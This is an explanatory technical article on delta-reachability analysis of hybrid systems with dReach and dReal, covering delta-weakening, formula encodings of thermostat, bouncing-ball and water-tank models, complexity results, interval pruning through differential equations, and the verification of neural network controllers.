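# Delta-reachability of hybrid systems with dReach, and its use for neural network controllers

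## Hybrid systems, reachability and the tolerance delta

dReach is an open-source program that checks whether a hybrid system can get into an unsafe state. A hybrid system mixes continuous motion with sudden switches. Henzinger, in *The Theory of Hybrid Automata*, gives the example of a car engine: fuel injection is a continuous process, while the microprocessor that regulates it works in discrete steps. Gao, Kong and colleagues (2014), in *δ-Complete Analysis for Bounded Reachability of Hybrid Systems*, presented dReach together with the theory behind it.

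The user gives dReach a model, a description of the unsafe states, limits on time and the number of mode switches, and a small positive tolerance called delta. dReach then returns "safe" or "delta-unsafe". "Safe" means that the model cannot reach an unsafe state within the limits, and this answer is not subject to numerical error. "Delta-unsafe" means that the model can reach an unsafe state within those limits when every condition is relaxed by delta. Researchers later drew on the same theory to try to verify neural networks that control physical machines.

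### A thermostat as a hybrid automaton

The usual model of a hybrid system is the hybrid automaton. It has finitely many modes, each with its own differential equations, and rules for jumping from one mode to another. Henzinger illustrates it with a thermostat, whose only variable is the temperature x. The room cools according to dx/dt = −0.1x in the mode Off and warms according to dx/dt = 5 − 0.1x in the mode On. The system starts in Off with x at 20 degrees.

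The continuous motion inside a mode is a flow, and a switch between modes is a jump. The thermostat's jump conditions allow it to switch from Off to On once x < 19 and, in the full model, back to Off once x > 21. Each mode also has an invariant, a condition that must hold as long as the system stays in that mode. The invariant is x ≥ 18 in Off and x ≤ 22 in On, so the thermostat must switch on before x falls below 18 and switch off before x rises above 22.

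A trajectory is one possible history of the system that obeys all its rules: a flow, then a jump, then another flow, and so on. Starting at 20 degrees, the temperature follows 20e^(−0.1t). It passes 19 after about 0.51 time units and 18 after about 1.05. The heater can come on at any moment in between, so even this small model has infinitely many trajectories from a single starting state. A proof of safety must show that none of them reaches an unsafe state, which simulation can't do because it samples only some of them.

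An unsafe set is a region of modes and values that the designer wants the system to avoid, such as every state with x ≥ 23. The set is reachable if some trajectory enters it. dReach deals with bounded reachability, that is, whether the system can enter the unsafe set with at most k jumps and at most M time units in each mode. With k = 3 and M = 2, the analysis covers up to four flows and eight time units in all, but not a violation that needs a fourth jump.

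A reader can check by hand that x never reaches 23 in the thermostat example. The On mode ends at 22 degrees at the latest, and the Off mode only cools. Most systems of interest have several interacting variables and cannot be checked this easily.

### Why the exact question has no general algorithm

Reachability is decidable for automata in which every variable is a clock that runs at rate 1, meaning that some algorithm always gives the right answer. According to Henzinger, adding one stopwatch, a clock that certain modes can halt, makes reachability undecidable. The proof uses two-counter machines, which are simple programs with two whole-number counters that they can raise, lower and test for zero. These machines can carry out any computation, and no algorithm can decide for every one of them whether it halts. A hybrid automaton can simulate such a machine by storing the counters in the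 exact values of its real variables, and it can enter a particular mode only when the machine halts. An algorithm for reachability would therefore also decide whether the machine halts.

This argument needs an unlimited number of jumps. Gao and colleagues write that even bounded reachability is undecidable for simple classes of hybrid automata. That seems too strong if the number of jumps is fixed and the rates are constant, because Henzinger's own results let one compute exactly which states such an automaton can reach in one more flow or jump, provided all its conditions are linear inequalities, and one can repeat that computation k times.

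With nonlinear functions, bounding the number of jumps no longer makes exact reachability decidable. In *δ-Decidability over the Reals*, Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012) recall that no algorithm can decide whether formulas over the real numbers have solutions if they may contain addition, multiplication and sine, because sine can be used to encode whole numbers and equations between them. They also report that confining the variables to bounded ranges does not by itself make the general problem decidable. Part of the obstacle is that a computer cannot prove a real number is exactly zero by computing its digits, however many it produces.

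### Delta-weakening and the decidability theorem

Gao and colleagues responded by changing the question slightly. Any condition in a formula can be written as t > 0 or t ≥ 0, where t is an expression in the variables. The delta-weakening of the formula replaces these with t > −δ and t ≥ −δ, where δ is the chosen tolerance, and leaves the ranges of the variables unchanged. *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals* (Gao, Avigad and Clarke, 2012) gives the example of x = 0, which becomes |x| ≤ δ. Any values that satisfy the original formula also satisfy the weakened one.

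The delta-decidability theorem then runs as follows. For any positive rational δ there is an algorithm that takes any bounded sentence built from computable functions and correctly returns one of two answers:

- the sentence is false, or
- its delta-weakening is true.

Both answers can be correct at once, in which case the algorithm may return either. If the sentence states that a solution exists, the first answer is called unsat and the second delta-sat.

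"Bounded" means every variable ranges over a bounded interval. "Computable" means a machine can approximate the function's value to any desired precision from good enough approximations of its arguments. Polynomials, exponentials and sine are computable, and so are the solutions of Lipschitz-continuous differential equations, in which the rates of change at two states differ by at most a fixed multiple of the distance between the states. For the thermostat, that multiple is 0.1 in both modes.

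The inequality x² + 0.005 ≤ 0, with x between −1 and 1, illustrates the theorem. It has no solution, but at δ = 0.01 the weakened version is x² + 0.005 ≤ 0.01, which every x within about 0.07 of zero satisfies. Unsat and delta-sat are then both correct answers, so a solver may return delta-sat for a formula that has no solution. At δ = 0.001 the weakened version has no solution either, so only unsat is correct.

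The proof in *δ-Decidability over the Reals* shows why slack helps. Gao and colleagues reduce a bounded sentence to a single real number α by taking a minimum for every "and" and "for all", and a maximum for every "or" and "there exists". Leaving aside the difference between strict and weak inequalities, the sentence is true when α ≥ 0 and its weakening is true when α ≥ −δ. No algorithm can decide in general whether α ≥ 0, since α may be exactly zero. With slack, it is enough to approximate α with an error below δ/4. If the approximation is at least −δ/2, then α is above −δ and the weakening is true. Otherwise, α is negative and the sentence is false.

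In the example, α is −0.005. When δ = 0.01, the threshold −δ/2 is also −0.005, so rounding alone would determine the answer.

dReach puts the theorem to use by writing a bounded reachability question as formulas of this kind and handing them to dReal, a solver for formulas over the real numbers. (dReal does not compute α. It searches by narrowing intervals.) Gao and colleagues apply the weakening to every part of the automaton: the flows, jumps, invariants, starting conditions and unsafe set. They prove that, under mild conditions on the model, an algorithm can always return either "safe" for the exact automaton or "delta-unsafe" for the weakened one.

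### What each answer is worth

"Safe" rests on unsat and applies to the automaton exactly as the user wrote it, while "delta-unsafe" rests on delta-sat and applies to the weakened automaton. If the exact system can reach the unsafe set within the bounds, "delta-unsafe" is the only correct answer, so a real violation never passes as safe. The only possible error is to report a safe system as delta-unsafe. *Safe & Robust Reachability Analysis of Hybrid Systems* (Moggi, Farjudian and colleagues, 2017) makes the same point about over-approximation in general, which can add bad states that the system never reaches and so raise false alarms.

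Suppose the thermostat's designer declares every temperature above 22 unsafe. The exact system is safe, since its temperature never exceeds 22. With δ = 0.01, the invariant of the On mode loosens to x ≤ 22.01 and the unsafe set grows to x > 21.99, so a trajectory that warms to 22 now counts as a violation. A smaller δ does not remove the overlap, because the exact system already reaches the edge of the original unsafe set. If the unsafe set is x ≥ 23 instead, the weakened thermostat stays below 22.1 and the weakened unsafe set begins at 22.99, so "safe" is the only correct answer.

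Gao and colleagues argue that, for reasonable choices of delta, a delta-unsafe system should count as unsafe, because no physical system escapes slight perturbations. The dReal project's web page on dReach goes further and describes the two answers, "safe" and "delta-unsafe", as "not weaker than the precise ones". That is right for "safe". It holds for "delta-unsafe" only if the reader already accepts that being unsafe under a small perturbation is as bad as being unsafe without one. In the exact sense, "delta-unsafe" is a weaker answer, since it leaves open whether the original model is unsafe.

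The relaxation applies to the formula as written, so equivalent formulas can give different results at the same δ, as acknowledged in the 2014 paper. Multiplying the inequality above by 100 gives 100x² + 0.5 ≤ 0, which also has no solutions. At δ = 0.01 the weakened version is 100x² + 0.5 ≤ 0.01, which still has no solutions, so the false alarm disappears. Similarly, a thermostat model that measures temperature in thousandths of a degree has a thousand times less slack at δ = 0.01 than one that uses degrees.

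Delta also behaves somewhat differently from physical noise. A real disturbance could build up over time, but the weakened flow condition lets the temperature at the end of a flow differ from the true solution by up to δ, however long the flow lasts. Whether a given δ is "reasonable" therefore depends on the units and the form of the equations, so a reader needs to know both to interpret a delta-unsafe result.

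### Robustness as a way around undecidability

The idea that a little noise makes verification easier is older than dReach. In *Analysis of hybrid systems*, Fränzle (1999) devised a verification method for linear and polynomial hybrid systems. The method can fail only where safety depends on the absence of noise, which he considered unlikely in real systems. He also showed that safety becomes fully decidable if one ignores low-probability effects of noise. Gao and colleagues credit this work as among the first to recognise the benefit of robustness, but add that such theoretical results did not translate directly into practical solvers.

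Whether reachability is decidable under noise depends largely on how the noise is defined. In *Robust Undecidability of Timed and Hybrid Systems*, Henzinger and Raskin (2000) considered automata that accept only whole bundles of nearly identical trajectories. They found that reachability stays undecidable even for automata whose rates are only required to lie in fixed intervals, because each computation can be encoded in a bundle of positive width that small errors don't destroy. This is consistent with the delta-decidability theorem, since their proof relies on arbitrarily thin bundles and an unlimited number of jumps. dReach uses a tolerance that the user fixes in advance, bounds the number of jumps, and may give either answer in the overlap.

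Gao and colleagues call a sentence delta-robust if its weakening is true only when the sentence itself is true. Their algorithm decides exactly whether such a sentence is true. But they prove that, where truth is undecidable, no algorithm can recognise the delta-robust sentences, so there is no general test for whether a delta-unsafe answer is spurious. A user can lower δ and run the check again, but this resolves the question only if the new answer is unsat, which shows that the earlier one was spurious.

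Recent work tries to keep the benefits of robustness without changing the exact question. Abou El Wafa and Platzer (2026), in *Complete Robust Hybrid Systems Reachability*, restrict where strict and weak inequalities may appear and show that every true reachability claim in the restricted language has a proof, with no delta and no limit on time or jumps. Platzer and Qian (2026), in *Differential Equation Inductive Robustness Axiomatization*, treat safety for polynomial differential equations over bounded time. Much like dReach, their algorithm still either proves safety or correctly reports that safety fails under a perturbation δ, but it can also handle starting states that touch the edge of the unsafe region.

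### Neural networks as controllers

In a closed loop, a controller reads measurements of a physical system (the plant) and sends back a control input, which changes the plant and so the next measurements. A neural controller is a trained neural network used as the controller. *Verisig* (Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues, 2018) defines it as a layered function h from measurements y to control inputs u. Each hidden layer computes a(Wy + b) from its input y, where the matrix W and the vector b are set by training and the activation function a acts on each entry separately. The paper considers two smooth activations: the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−y)), which rises from 0 to 1, and the hyperbolic tangent, or tanh, which rises from −1 to 1. The last layer is usually linear.

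Many earlier verification tools assumed a different activation, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, which is max{0, y}. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so a solver can split it into finitely many cases and treat each with linear constraints. This works well for checking properties of the network alone, such as whether its output stays in a certain range when its input does. It does not extend to the loop of network and plant, because a typical plant has nonlinear differential equations, which linear constraints cannot express. Exceptions include linear systems in discrete time. One could train a second ReLU network to approximate the plant, but Ivanov and colleagues point out that it is unclear how a proof about that network would carry over to the plant.

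The theory of delta-decisions covers sigmoid and tanh because both are computable functions. A bounded formula can therefore contain the network and the plant's differential equations together, and the delta-decidability theorem still applies. The theorem guarantees that an algorithm exists, but not that any program will finish in a useful time on a network of realistic size.

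## From a bouncing ball to a formula

dReach reads a hybrid automaton from a text file and translates it into formulas for dReal. Kong, Gao and colleagues (2015), in *dReach*, illustrate the file format with a ball that falls through air, hits the floor and bounces back more slowly. The ball's motion has an exact solution, so one can work out the right answer by hand and compare it with the answers the formula permits.

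### The input file

A dReach file has five parts: constants, variables, modes, a starting condition and a goal. The goal is the set of states the user wants to test for reachability, so in a safety check, it is the unsafe set.

The constants in the ball file are a drag coefficient D = 0.45 and an elasticity K = 0.9, so the ball keeps 90% of its speed when it bounces. The variables are the height x, from 0 to 15 metres, and the upward velocity v, from −18 to 18 metres per second. Gravity, g, is 9.8. A special time variable ranges from 0 to 3 seconds, which sets M, the bound on how long the ball can stay in a mode before it jumps. The delta-decidability theorem requires these finite ranges.

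The ball has one mode for falling and one for rising. In both, dx/dt = v.

| | Mode 1: falling | Mode 2: rising |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant | v ≤ 0 and x ≥ 0 | v ≥ 0 and x ≥ 0 |
| Flow as published | dv/dt = −g − Dv² | dv/dt = −g + Dv² |
| Flow with corrected drag | dv/dt = −g + Dv² | dv/dt = −g − Dv² |
| Guard | x = 0 | v = 0 |
| Reset | x′ = x, v′ = −Kv | x′ = x, v′ = v |
| Next mode | 2 | 1 |

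The guard is the condition under which a jump may happen. The reset relates the values just after the jump, marked with a prime, to the values just before it. As in the thermostat, the guard only permits a jump, and the invariant forces it. A ball that reaches the floor with v < 0 must bounce, because falling further would make x negative.

The ball starts in mode 1 with v = 0 and x ≥ 5, so one run covers every drop from 5 to 15 metres. The goal is to be in mode 1 with x ≥ 0.45. On the command line, the user can set δ (0.001 by default), the maximum number of jumps k (3 by default), and the minimum number of jumps to check.

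### Two errors in the published file

Drag should oppose the motion. In mode 1 the ball falls, so drag should push it up, but the published term −Dv² pushes it down along with gravity. In mode 2 the ball rises, and the published drag term pushes it up.

Under the published equations, a ball dropped from 5 metres would hit the floor at 44 metres per second, compared with 9.9 in a vacuum. But the file limits speeds to 18, which the ball reaches after falling about 3.1 metres. Because of this limit, no ball in the published model reaches the floor, so any formula with at least one jump is unsatisfiable.

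The other error is in the goal. The ball starts in mode 1 at a height of at least 5 metres, so it already satisfies x ≥ 0.45. The check begins with zero jumps, so a run with the default settings should immediately return "delta-unsafe".

These errors are in an example, not in the program, but they have persisted. Kong's slides, *δ-Reachability Analysis for Hybrid Systems*, build the formula from the same reversed drag. The model file on the dReal project's web page has the correct signs, with D = 0.1 and K = 0.95. However, the formula printed below it has different constants and a drag proportional to v instead of v², so it must come from another version of the model.

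### What the corrected ball does

With the corrected signs, a ball dropped from height h lands at a speed u given by u² = (g/D)(1 − e^(−2Dh)). A ball that leaves the floor at speed u rises to a height of ln(1 + Du²/g)/(2D). Applying the two formulas in turn, with a loss of 10% of the speed at each bounce, gives these values:

| | Drop from 5 m | Drop from 15 m |
|---|---|---|
| Speed at first impact | 4.64 m/s | 4.67 m/s |
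| Peak after first bounce | 0.6537 m | 0.6593 m |
| Speed at second impact | 3.11 m/s | 3.12 m/s |
| Peak after second bounce | 0.3419 m | 0.3437 m |

The starting height makes little difference because drag keeps the ball from falling faster than √(g/D), or about 4.67 metres per second.

Each bounce takes two jumps, one at the floor and one at the peak. After two jumps the ball is back in mode 1 at a height of about 0.65 metres, so the goal of 0.45 is reachable. After four jumps it is at 0.34 metres and can only fall, so the goal is unreachable. After an odd number of jumps the ball is in mode 2, which the goal excludes. The user must set dReach's minimum and maximum number of jumps to the same value to get these answers, because otherwise the starting state already satisfies the goal.

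The file also limits each mode to 3 seconds, but a ball dropped from 15 metres needs about 3.5 seconds to land. The formulas with jumps therefore cover only drops from up to about 12.5 metres, and an unsat answer for four jumps would not apply to higher ones. This does no harm here, because the higher drops lead to practically the same peaks. In another model, too short a time limit could hide a real violation.

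### Unrolling the ball into a formula

To build the formula, dReach writes out a trajectory step by step, where each step is one flow. Step i has its own variables: the start values xᵢ and vᵢ, the end values xᵢᵗ and vᵢᵗ, and the duration tᵢ. Leaving out the invariants, the formula for the corrected ball with two jumps states that there are values that meet all of these conditions:

- Start: x₀ ≥ 5 and v₀ = 0.
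- First fall: (x₀ᵗ, v₀ᵗ) is the state that the falling equations lead to from (x₀, v₀) after time t₀.
- Bounce: x₀ᵗ = 0, x₁ = x₀ᵗ and v₁ = −Kv₀ᵗ.
- Rise: (x₁ᵗ, v₁ᵗ) is the state that the rising equations lead to from (x₁, v₁) after time t₁.
- Peak: v₁ᵗ = 0, x₂ = x₁ᵗ and v₂ = v₁ᵗ.
- Second fall: (x₂ᵗ, v₂ᵗ) is the state that the falling equations lead to from (x₂, v₂) after time t₂.
- Goal: x₂ᵗ ≥ 0.45.

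One solution has x₀ = 5, t₀ ≈ 1.40, t₁ ≈ 0.35 and t₂ = 0, which leaves the ball at its first peak of 0.654 metres.

The formula expresses the two falls and the rise as integral constraints. In the first fall, for example, v₀ᵗ equals v₀ plus the integral of −g + Dv² from time 0 to t₀. dReach passes the differential equations to dReal, which computes bounds on their solutions. It therefore does not need an explicit formula for the solution, which most nonlinear differential equations lack.

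For k jumps through a fixed sequence of modes, the general pattern is

init(s₀) ∧ flow(s₀, s₀ᵗ, t₀) ∧ jump(s₀ᵗ, s₁) ∧ flow(s₁, s₁ᵗ, t₁) ∧ … ∧ flow(sₖ, sₖᵗ, tₖ) ∧ unsafe(sₖᵗ)

where ∧ means "and", and sᵢ and sᵢᵗ stand for the values of all variables at the start and end of step i. The formula tests the unsafe condition only at the end of the last flow. This is enough because the duration tₖ is free: if a trajectory enters the unsafe set halfway through a flow, the solver can choose a shorter tₖ that ends the flow there. To cover trajectories with fewer jumps, dReach generates a separate formula for each number of jumps from 0 to k. The system is safe within the bounds if all of these formulas are unsat, while a single delta-sat answer makes it delta-unsafe.

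### Choosing the modes

The ball always alternates between its two modes, but most automata offer a choice of jumps. With m modes there are up to mᵏ⁺¹ sequences, too many to write out one by one. Gao and colleagues therefore leave the choice of mode at each step to the solver. For every mode q and step i, they introduce a Boolean variable b that is true if the system is in mode q during step i. For each step, the formula lists the possible jumps and flows, joined by "or". Each option includes a condition that makes the Boolean for its mode true and all the others for that step false. If the solver picks a jump from mode 1 to mode 2, it must use the flow of mode 2 in the next step.

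In this condition, the 2014 paper mistakenly prints a negation sign before the Boolean for the next mode. Taken literally, the formula would require that Boolean to be both true and false, so every formula with a jump would be unsat. The accompanying explanation makes the intended meaning clear. The files that dReach generates replace the Booleans with a numerical variable for the mode at each step.

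The formula grows linearly with the number of jumps. The ball needs six variables per step: two start values, two end values, a duration and a mode. A run with k jumps therefore needs 6(k + 1) variables. *Satisfiability Modulo ODEs* (Gao, Kong and Clarke, 2013) reports matching counts of 66, 126 and 246 for a ball with drag at 10, 20 and 40 jumps. With δ = 0.01, dReal returned delta-sat for 10 and 20 jumps and unsat for 40, each in under a second. One would expect these answers from a ball that loses height with every bounce. The 2014 paper lists much longer times for 10 and 20 jumps, about 8 and 39 seconds, on the same type of machine with the same δ.

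*Model Checking for Rectangular Hybrid Systems* (2022) uses a quantifier over the steps instead of writing out each one. The method is for automata whose rates of change only have to lie in fixed intervals.

### When delta is too large for the goal

Suppose the user changes the goal to x ≥ 0.344 and checks exactly four jumps. The highest possible second peak is 0.3437 metres, so the exact goal is out of reach by about 0.0003 metres. With the default δ of 0.001, the weakened goal is x ≥ 0.343. The ball reaches this height on its second bounce if it is dropped from above about 6.1 metres and lands in time. Unsat and delta-sat are therefore both correct answers, and dReach may return delta-sat, which would be a false alarm.

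Lowering δ to 0.0001, which is smaller than the gap of 0.0003, isn't enough because the weakening applies to every condition in the formula, not just the goal. The ball may end each flow slightly too high, gain a little height in a jump, and leave the floor slightly too fast. By a rough calculation, these gains and the weakened goal add up to about eight times δ over four jumps. At δ = 0.0001 that is 0.0008 metres, still more than the gap. At δ = 0.00001 it is 0.00008 metres, which is below the gap, so only unsat is correct.

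The same calculation casts doubt on using a large δ for long unrollings. The web page's example has exactly ten jumps and δ = 0.1, and dReal finds a witness in which the ball starts between 8.72 and 8.73 metres and reaches 0.45 metres after five bounces. Weakening the goal alone lowers the required height to 0.35 metres, and the other conditions add more slack, so the witness is weak evidence about the exact ball. The conclusion is still true in this case, because the formulas above give a height of about 0.65 metres after the fifth bounce for a ball that starts at that height with the D and K from the web page's file.

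### Conditions that must hold throughout a flow

An invariant has to hold at every moment of a flow, not only at its two ends. For the ball, checking the ends is enough, because its height and velocity each change in only one direction within each mode. That would no longer be true if a modeller merged rising and falling into a single mode and added a ceiling with the invariant x ≤ 0.5. A ball that leaves the floor at 4.2 metres per second and lands again would satisfy the invariant at both ends of its flight but violate it in between, where it rises to about 0.66 metres.

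dReach therefore adds a condition of the form "for all times t′ from 0 to tᵢ, the state at time t′ satisfies the invariant". The formula now has two kinds of quantifier: there exist start values, end values and durations such that, for all times in each flow, the invariants hold. Gao and colleagues showed in 2013 how to solve formulas of this type when "for all" applies only to time. The generated files contain this condition under the keyword forall_t, and also state the invariant separately for the start and end of each flow.

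The 2013 and 2014 papers write the invariant condition slightly differently, which matters once the formula is weakened by δ. The 2013 paper applies the invariant directly to the solution of the differential equation, so weakening only loosens the invariant by δ. The 2014 paper requires every state x on the trajectory to satisfy the invariant, which is logically the same as requiring that every x is either off the trajectory or satisfies the invariant. "Off the trajectory" has the form "distance > 0", which weakens to "distance > −δ" and is then always true. Read literally, the weakened 2014 formula therefore has invariants that no longer restrict anything. "Safe" answers would still be correct, but there would be many more false alarms.

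### Flows with more than one possible future

So far, the state at the start of a flow has determined everything that follows. A flow is nondeterministic if the same starting state can lead to different states after the same time. For example, gusts of wind might make the drag coefficient vary unpredictably between 0.4 and 0.5 during a flight. (A coefficient that is unknown but constant is easier: the modeller can make it an extra variable whose rate of change is zero, and the flow is deterministic again.)

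If a ball leaves the floor at 4.2 metres per second with drag at 0.5 throughout, it rises to about 0.64 metres and satisfies the invariant, which limits its height to 0.66 metres. With drag at 0.4, it would rise to 0.68 metres and violate the invariant. The formula should count the first flight as a possible trajectory. However, the 2014 encoding requires every state the ball could be in at each moment to satisfy the invariant, so the second flight would rule out the first. If the first flight led to an unsafe state, the formula could be unsat even though the system is unsafe, which is a much worse error than a false alarm.

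The correct condition is that there exists a trajectory that satisfies the invariant at all times. This is a second-order statement because "there exists" refers to a function of time. The delta-decidability theorem covers only first-order formulas, whose quantifiers refer to numbers. Gao and colleagues conjecture that no first-order formula can fully replace the second-order one in general.

Gao and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that invariants are strictly imposed, meaning that if two flows begin in the same state, at any later moment either both satisfy the invariant or both violate it. One flow can then represent all the others from that state, and the first-order encoding is correct. They say earlier work relied on a similar assumption without stating it. Deterministic flows always meet the condition. The ball in gusty wind under a ceiling does not, so their decidability theorem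 for hybrid automata does not apply to it. A user with a nondeterministic model needs to check this assumption before relying on a "safe" answer.

### How hard the problem is

The form of the formula also determines how much computation a bounded check may need in the worst case. The relevant complexity classes are NP and Σ₂ᴾ. A problem is in NP if a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the length of the input. A problem is in Σ₂ᴾ, on the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, if it has the form "is there an a such that, for all b, some condition holds?" and the condition can be checked in polynomial time.

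Let C be a complexity class that covers all functions in the model and the unsafe set. The theorem in the 2014 paper places bounded delta-reachability in

- NP relative to C, if the automaton has no invariants;
- Σ₂ᴾ relative to C, if it has strictly imposed invariants.

"Relative to C" means that the algorithm can call a subroutine for problems in C, and the subroutine's running time isn't counted. The invariants raise the problem by one level because they add the quantifier "for all times".

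If the model contains only linear or polynomial functions, its flows are polynomial expressions rather than solutions of general differential equations. The subroutine then adds no complexity, and the problem ranges from NP-complete to Σ₂ᴾ-complete. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. If the model contains differential equations whose right-hand sides can be computed in polynomial time, the problem is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory, with no limit on time. Solving such differential equations is already PSPACE-complete, so the jumps and invariants do not raise the complexity further.

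Gao and colleagues describe the complexity as comparable to that of SAT, the NP-complete problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a Boolean formula. This comparison holds for polynomial automata without invariants. For the models dReach mainly targets, which have nonlinear differential equations, the problem is harder than SAT unless NP and PSPACE are equal. They also warn that in the worst case the running time grows exponentially in all the input parameters, including the precision set by δ and the size of the variables' ranges.

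### Several automata at once

Many systems consist of several automata that affect one another. *SMT Encoding of Hybrid Systems in dReal* (Bae, Kong and Gao, 2015) uses the example of water tanks. Each tank has a pump with two modes, on and off. When the pump is on, the water level x changes at the rate (p − a√(2gx))/A, where p is the power of the pump and a and A depend on the outlet and the size of the tank. When the pump is off, the rate is −a√(2gx)/A. At fixed intervals, a controller switches the pump on if the level is too low and off if it is too high. The unsafe set contains the levels more than a small margin outside the desired range.

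When a pipe connects two tanks, the level in the second depends continuously on the level in the first. The ordinary encoding treats the pair as one automaton with a mode for every combination of pump settings. The number of combined modes is the product of the numbers of modes in the individual automata, so ten tanks, each with a pump that is either on or off, would have 1,024.

The automata can't be kept separate in the formula using dReal's original integral constraint, because it needs the complete set of differential equations and each tank supplies only part of that set. Bae and colleagues added an integral constraint with placeholders. A single constraint covers both tanks, and separate conditions fill each placeholder with the equation for that tank's current mode. The formula's size then grows with the sum of the tanks' mode counts. Ten tanks would need 20 equations for the water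 levels instead of 1,024 complete systems.

For two connected tanks and k = 3, the new encoding took 8 seconds and the ordinary one took 22,688 seconds, or more than six hours. The size of the formula cannot explain all of the difference, because with two tanks of two modes each, the sum and the product of the mode counts are both four, and the number of possible jumps per step only falls from 16 to 8. Bae and colleagues note that they applied no other heuristics, so the gap might be smaller with a better-tuned solver.

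In *Modular SMT-Based Analysis of Nonlinear Hybrid Systems*, Bae and Gao give two further reasons for the speed-up. dReal can solve the differential equations in smaller parts, and it can learn from a conflict between two connected automata and avoid repeating it. They also proved that the separate encoding has a solution exactly when the combined one does. Their method represents the unknown rate of change of each variable as a function to be filled in later, and each such function may appear in only one integral. For example, the equation dx/dt = x with starting values 1 and 2 has solutions e and 2e after one time unit. If both integrals shared one unknown function, no function would fit both, and the solver would wrongly return unsat.

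In experiments, the new encoding checked three connected thermostats at k = 2 in under 15 seconds, while the ordinary encoding gave no answer within 12 hours. The speedup tended to be larger for bigger models and for unsat cases. When the solution was easy to find, as in one case with two batteries, the two encodings took similar time.

These results are for dReal, not dReach, which in 2015 accepted only single automata. The new integral constraint did not yet support invariants, though Bae and Gao's later encoding includes them. In *Instrumenting an SMT Solver to Solve Hybrid Network Reachability Problems* (2016), Bryce, Bogomolov and colleagues worked on the search instead of the encoding. Their algorithm, HNSolve, first solves a version of the network that contains only its discrete behaviour, then uses the result to guide the order in which dReal assigns variables.

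## How the solver narrows boxes through a differential equation

After dReach writes a formula, dReal has to find values that satisfy it or prove that there are none. dReal builds on three existing packages. According to Gao and colleagues, opensmt handles the logical structure, realpaver narrows the ranges of the variables, and CAPD computes bounds on the solutions of differential equations.

### Choosing modes and shrinking boxes

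The SAT solver in the opensmt package treats each equation and inequality as a placeholder that is either true or false, and picks a combination of truth values that fits the "and"s and "or"s. For the ball with two jumps, it picks the mode sequence 1, 2, 1 and the matching flow and jump conditions. The numerical part of dReal then looks for values that meet all these conditions. If it proves that there are none, the SAT solver picks another combination. dReal returns unsat only when no combinations are left.

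The numerical part uses interval constraint propagation. It works on a box, which holds one interval for each variable and so covers infinitely many candidate solutions. Pruning shrinks a box without losing any solution of a constraint. In 2012, Gao and colleagues gave the example x − y² = 0, with x in [1, 2] and y in [0, 4]. When y is in [2, 4], x − y² lies between −15 and −2 and cannot be zero, so the solver can cut the range of y to [0, 2].

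The solver applies the constraints in turn until none of them shrinks the box further. If the box is empty, the solver discards it. If the box is so small that the computed range of every constraint is narrower than δ, the solver returns delta-sat with this box as the witness. Otherwise it splits one interval in two and repeats the process on each half. If it discards every box, the combination has no solution.

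### A differential equation as a constraint

To prune with a differential equation, dReal treats its solution as a constraint that links the start state x₀, the duration t and the end state xₜ. For dx/dt = −x, the constraint is xₜ = x₀e^(−t). Intervals for any two of these limit the third, which gives three pruning operators:

- Forward pruning encloses all states that the system can reach from the start box within the allowed durations, and keeps only the part of the end box that overlaps this enclosure.
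- Time pruning removes durations after which no trajectory from the start box can be in the end box.
- Backward pruning runs the equation in reverse from the end box, by changing the sign of every rate, and keeps only the part of the start box that overlaps the result.

The enclosures must be validated, meaning they are guaranteed to contain every solution that starts in the given box. dReal applies the operators in the order above, repeating until nothing changes.

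Suppose x follows dx/dt = −x, starts in [1, 2], flows for at most one time unit and must end in [0.2, 0.5]. With exact enclosures, the first round goes as follows:

| | Start | Duration | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Given | [1, 2] | [0, 1] | [0.2, 0.5] |
| After forward pruning | [1, 2] | [0, 1] | [0.368, 0.5] |
| After time pruning | [1, 2] | [0.693, 1] | [0.368, 0.5] |
| After backward pruning | [1, 1.359] | [0.693, 1] | [0.368, 0.5] |

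The lowest reachable value is 1·e^(−1), or about 0.368, so forward pruning raises the lower end of the final interval to that value. Even a trajectory that starts at 1 needs ln 2 ≈ 0.693 time units to fall to 0.5, which rules out shorter durations. Going backward from 0.5 for one time unit leads to 0.5e ≈ 1.359, so the trajectory can't have started any higher. A second round of pruning doesn't narrow the intervals further.

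If the final value had to be in [0.2, 0.3] instead, forward pruning would empty the box at once, because no trajectory gets below 0.368. The empty box proves that no trajectory can reach [0.2, 0.3] within one time unit.

The box in the last row of the table still contains combinations that are not solutions. For example, a start at 1.359 with a duration of 0.693 leads to 0.68, which is outside the end interval. At δ = 0.001 the solver therefore has to split the box. If it halves the duration interval at 0.847, pruning reduces the shorter-duration half to starts in [1, 1.166] and ends in [0.429, 0.5]. Further splits lead to a box small enough to return as a witness.

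In a formula with several jumps, the end box of one flow limits the start box of the next, and backward pruning carries the unsafe condition towards the starting state. Kong and colleagues contrast dReach, which searches only for trajectories that end in the unsafe set, with tools that first compute a set containing all reachable states.

Backward pruning is less effective in strongly damped systems. Running dx/dt = −x in reverse gives dx/dt = x, which stretches an interval by a factor of e per time unit. With dx/dt = −50x, the factor is e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹, so the operator would remove almost nothing unless the duration was very short.

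To prune, Gao and colleagues cut the duration interval into short slices and enclose the states in each slice separately. The width of the slices limits the precision. In the example, with slices of 0.25, time pruning could discard only the first two and would leave [0.5, 1] instead of [0.693, 1].

The pseudocode in the 2013 paper has two slips. First, all three loops stop before they process the last slice. In the example, forward pruning would cover only durations up to 0.75 and cut the end interval to [0.472, 0.5], which loses real solutions and could lead to a false unsat. Second, the time-pruning loop advances only when a slice misses the end box, so it would never get past the first slice that intersects the box. The correctness proof relies on the formal definitions of the operators, which cover the whole interval.

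### Three conditions for delta-completeness

A solver is delta-complete if it always returns unsat or delta-sat and the answer is always correct. In 2012 Gao and colleagues set three conditions on a pruning operator for a constraint f = 0:

1. The pruned box lies inside the original box.
2. Unless the pruned box is empty, the computed range of f over it contains zero.
3. The pruned box contains every solution that the original box contained.

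The first condition prevents boxes from growing, so repeated splitting eventually makes them small enough for the search to end. The second makes delta-sat answers correct. If the computed range of f contains zero and is narrower than δ, then f is within δ of zero at every point in the box, so every point satisfies the weakened constraint. The third makes unsat answers correct, because the solver has discarded every box without losing a solution.

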